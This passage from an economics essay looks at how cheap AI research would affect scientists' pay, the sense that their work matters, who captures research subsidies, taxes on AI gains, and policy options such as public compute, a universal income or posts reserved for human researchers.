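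These reasons to employ experts don't guarantee that anybody will. A company pays for a human check if the mistakes it prevents would cost the company more than the check. If the mistakes would mostly harm other people, the company will employ too few experts unless the law requires more. Cities hire only as many firefighters as they expect to need, which is usually fewer than the number who want the job, and nobody has worked out how many mathematicians or chemists a society needs in reserve.

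### Accepting lower pay to do science

Researchers also work for reasons other than salary. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied job offers to biologists who were finishing postdocs. Only some of the employers let their scientists publish and pursue their own questions. Stern compared different offers to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money, which makes comparisons between people misleading. Offers with more scientific freedom came with lower pay, even when Stern left out universities.

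Suppose a biologist turns down $110,000 a year from a company that keeps its research secret and accepts $95,000 from one that allows publication. The second company saves $15,000 a year because the biologist enjoys science. If AI then takes over the enjoyable part and leaves the biologist to check its output, the biologist may want more than $95,000. Human researchers would then become more expensive relative to AI, both because their pay rises and because AI gets cheaper.

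However, researchers don't always accept low pay because they enjoy the work. The University of Kansas's *Study recommends changes to postdoctoral science positions* (2017) describes research by Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn on biomedical scientists. Ten years after the doctorate, those who had started in a postdoc earned on average $12,002 a year less than similar people who had skipped it. Many had presumably hoped for a professorship, which about one in five would get. The Transmitter gives a more recent share of 26% for life-science postdocs, with base pay of $61,008, and reports that a growing number of young scientists want to leave. If AI makes professorships even rarer, fewer people will accept low pay for the chance of getting one.

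### When work no longer matters

Many scientists want their work to make a difference as well as to be interesting. A postdoc might enjoy an experiment much less knowing that an AI system got the same result last week. Economists can model this by assuming that people value both their income and how much their work matters, as measured by their marginal product.

Suppose there are 100 units of machinery per person. A machine can work alone and produce A, or it can work with people. If h units per person work with people, then

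income per person = A × (100 − h) + √h

how much a person's work matters = √h ÷ 2

Owners divide the machines so that one more unit adds the same output whether it works with people or alone, which gives h = 1 ÷ (4 × A²). Until A reaches 0.05, owners do best to have all the machines work with people. As A rises further, more of them work alone. Suppose also that everybody receives an equal share of all output, so nobody becomes poor.

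The table sets everything to 1 at the point where machines begin to work alone. Its last three columns show wellbeing under different assumptions about what people want. The first assumes that income can fully make up for work that matters less, and wellbeing is the ordinary average of the two. The other two columns take the harmonic mean, which Jones uses for bottlenecks, so plenty of one thing can't make up for a lack of the other.

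| Productivity of machines working alone | Income | How much work matters | Income can make up for it | Income can't, equal weights | Income can't, 90% weight on income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.10 | 2.6 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.01 | 25 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

People end up far better off if income can make up for the loss, but otherwise they are miserable even with a fiftyfold rise in income and an equal share of the gains. In the last column, people care mostly about money and are best off when machines are about four times as productive as at the start. Progress beyond that point hurts them.

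In all three cases, wellbeing falls at first. When the machines working alone become 10% more productive, income rises by less than half a per cent, because the machines that switch to working alone were almost as useful before. But people's work matters 9% less. A wage subsidy can't fix this, because it raises people's pay but not what they contribute.

Nobody knows which column is closest to the truth. The biologists Stern studied gave up freedom for money or money for freedom, so income can make up for losing a little freedom, but that doesn't show whether any amount could make up for losing all of it. Marginal product is also a crude measure of whether work matters to someone. Chess is thriving, as Barak notes, even though computers beat every human at it, because players care about their rank among people.

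Chess may be an exception, because it is a game that spectators enjoy watching people play. A reader of Noahpinion described a father who was known locally for identifying birds by sight and song. On his last visit to a nature reserve, strangers approached him with reverence. Apps can now identify birds too. The reader argued that people need status as they need love or security, and get it by being good at something. For a scientist who goes to the laboratory for this reason, a generous pension would replace the salary but not the status.

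### Who benefits from research subsidies

Governments could respond to cheap AI by spending more on research, but the extra money might go to different people than before. As Goolsbee found in 1998, part of it has usually gone into higher wages for researchers. A simple formula shows how large that part is. If ε is the percentage by which the supply of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%, then for a small increase in spending

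share that goes to higher pay = 1 ÷ (1 + ε)

Suppose a field has a payroll of $100 million and the government adds $10 million. If the elasticity of labor supply, ε, is 0.25, about $8 million goes to raises for people who would have worked in the field anyway, and only $2 million pays for additional work.

Wage increases in Goolsbee's data were largest in fields related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Postrel reports in *rerouting the pork barrel* that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, saw no such rise. Companies without government contracts had to pay the higher wages too, so some did less research. Goolsbee concluded that standard estimates of how well research subsidies work may be 30% to 50% too high.

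Later evidence supports this. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied Dutch companies from 1997 to 2004. When the subsidised fraction of R&D wages rose by 10%, those wages rose by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, criticised American policymakers for subsidising demand for scientists without checking whether the supply could respond.

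If machines replace these scarce researchers, a larger research grant buys compute instead of funding $8 million in raises, and the money goes to the companies that sell AI and chips. How much they keep as profit depends on the supply of compute. If chips and electricity are short, more demand mainly raises their price, as it raised physicists' pay. But academic research is a small part of the market. Anthropic alone spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter, so another $10 million for a university laboratory wouldn't noticeably change the price. The laboratory would get nearly $10 million worth of additional computing at market prices.

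Taxpayers could therefore get more research for their money than in Goolsbee's time, while researchers could lose one way that public spending raised their pay. A supplier without close competitors could still keep much of the subsidy by charging more. In the model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), subsidies for compute always raise the profits of the company that provides the AI model. They lower the profits of the companies that build products on it if compute is expensive enough, but everybody gains when compute is relatively cheap.

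American grants can already pay for AI. The National Science Foundation's budget form has a line for computer services. Under federal rules from October 2024, universities generally add overhead to these charges, as they do to salaries. At an overhead rate of 50%, $20,000 of computer services or salaries costs the grant $30,000. A $20,000 server costs it only $20,000, because equipment priced at $10,000 or more is exempt from overhead. The rules therefore favour buying a machine over renting AI, but they don't favour AI over people.

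Some programmes pay for AI more directly. In January 2024, the foundation started a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which offers researchers computing time, some of it donated by companies. Collas also mentions expMath, a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, which aims to speed up pure mathematics with AI. Many young mathematicians still pay for their own AI subscriptions.

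### Taxing the gains

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that sharing the gains from AI will involve taxes "on people like me", and perhaps on AI companies in particular. OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on capital gains at the top, on corporate income or on lasting returns from AI. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, cite both and work out which taxes could leave every group of workers at least as well off as before AI.

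One model has three groups of workers. AI replaces some, such as routine coders and data analysts, whose pay falls. Others, such as doctors and teachers, use AI but can't be replaced by it, and their pay rises in line with the economy. The third group can build AI as well as use it, and its pay rises faster than the economy. Because total output grows, a tax on the builders can compensate the people AI replaces.

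The right tax depends on the aim. In the following invented example, there is one builder for every worker whom AI replaces.

| | Before AI | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of a replaceable worker | $100,000 | $80,000 | $70,000 |
| Pay of a builder | $100,000 | $130,000 | $400,000 |
| Tax on builders that restores the other worker's old income | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Tax on builders that gives both the same income | 0% | 19% | 41% |

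If the aim is only to prevent losses, the tax rate rises at first and then falls, because the builders become so rich that a small part of their pay is enough to cover the losses. The rate has to keep rising if everybody is to gain equally.

If one company controls AI, it holds back production to keep the price high, so wages change less but there is also less to share. At first, a tax on its profits can't raise enough to compensate the people who lose, because their losses grow faster than the profits. Builders have to pay part of the compensation until the profits catch up.

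The main objection to these taxes is that people and companies may avoid them. Jackson and Kanik assume that everybody works the same amount whatever the tax and that workers can't move abroad, but the best-paid AI researchers can. A tax on builders' pay would also raise less and less if labour's share of income tends to zero, as in Restrepo's model. Governments would then have to tax compute or other capital.

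### Spending the money on people or machines

A government that has raised the money still has to decide how to spend it. The $1.2 billion a year that research mathematicians at American universities cost could pay for very different things:

| Policy | What $1.2 billion a year would provide | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Public compute | $150,000 of computing for each of the 8,000 | Suppliers get the money, and researchers still need a salary |
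| Universal income | About $4.50 for each American adult | A useful payment costs vastly more |
| Posts reserved for people | All 8,000 posts | Funders have to keep paying when AI's results are cheaper |

Public compute would do most for researchers who have a job but can't afford the best models. It would also make human time scarcer, because people would have to check the answers. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $2.33 per physics problem, $1.2 billion would pay for about 500 million answers. If each took an hour to check, that would be a year's work for roughly 250,000 people, which is one rough guess at the number of living mathematicians with a doctorate. A public programme that paid only for computing would leave many answers unread.

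A universal income would give everyone a small version of the private income that let Darwin do research without being paid for it. At $1,000 a month for each of about 265 million American adults, it would cost $3.2 trillion a year, six times the total pay of the country's R&D workers, so the money would have to come from AI's gains across the whole economy. A mathematician could live on it modestly and keep doing mathematics, but someone who used to earn $100,000 a year would still lose most of that income. The payments also wouldn't make the work matter again, if that is what the person misses.

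Reserved posts are the only one of these policies that pays people specifically to do research. Barak describes a proposal by the mathematician Weinreich, who wants departments to reserve posts for people who avoid AI and to give more weight in tenure decisions to papers written without it. Barak objects that anyone who cares about the applications of mathematics can't ignore discoveries made with AI. It is also unclear whether a paper that cites such a discovery would still count as free of AI. A department could avoid both problems by reserving posts for people and letting them use any tools they like.

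Paying people to do research that AI could do more cheaply is easier to justify for today's researchers than for future ones. If AI had always solved the problems in mathematics, few people would want to ban it so that humans could be paid to solve them more slowly. But people who have spent twenty years on a subject reasonably expected that their skills would be needed. A government could pay them until retirement for that reason alone, and decide separately how many new mathematicians it wants to train.
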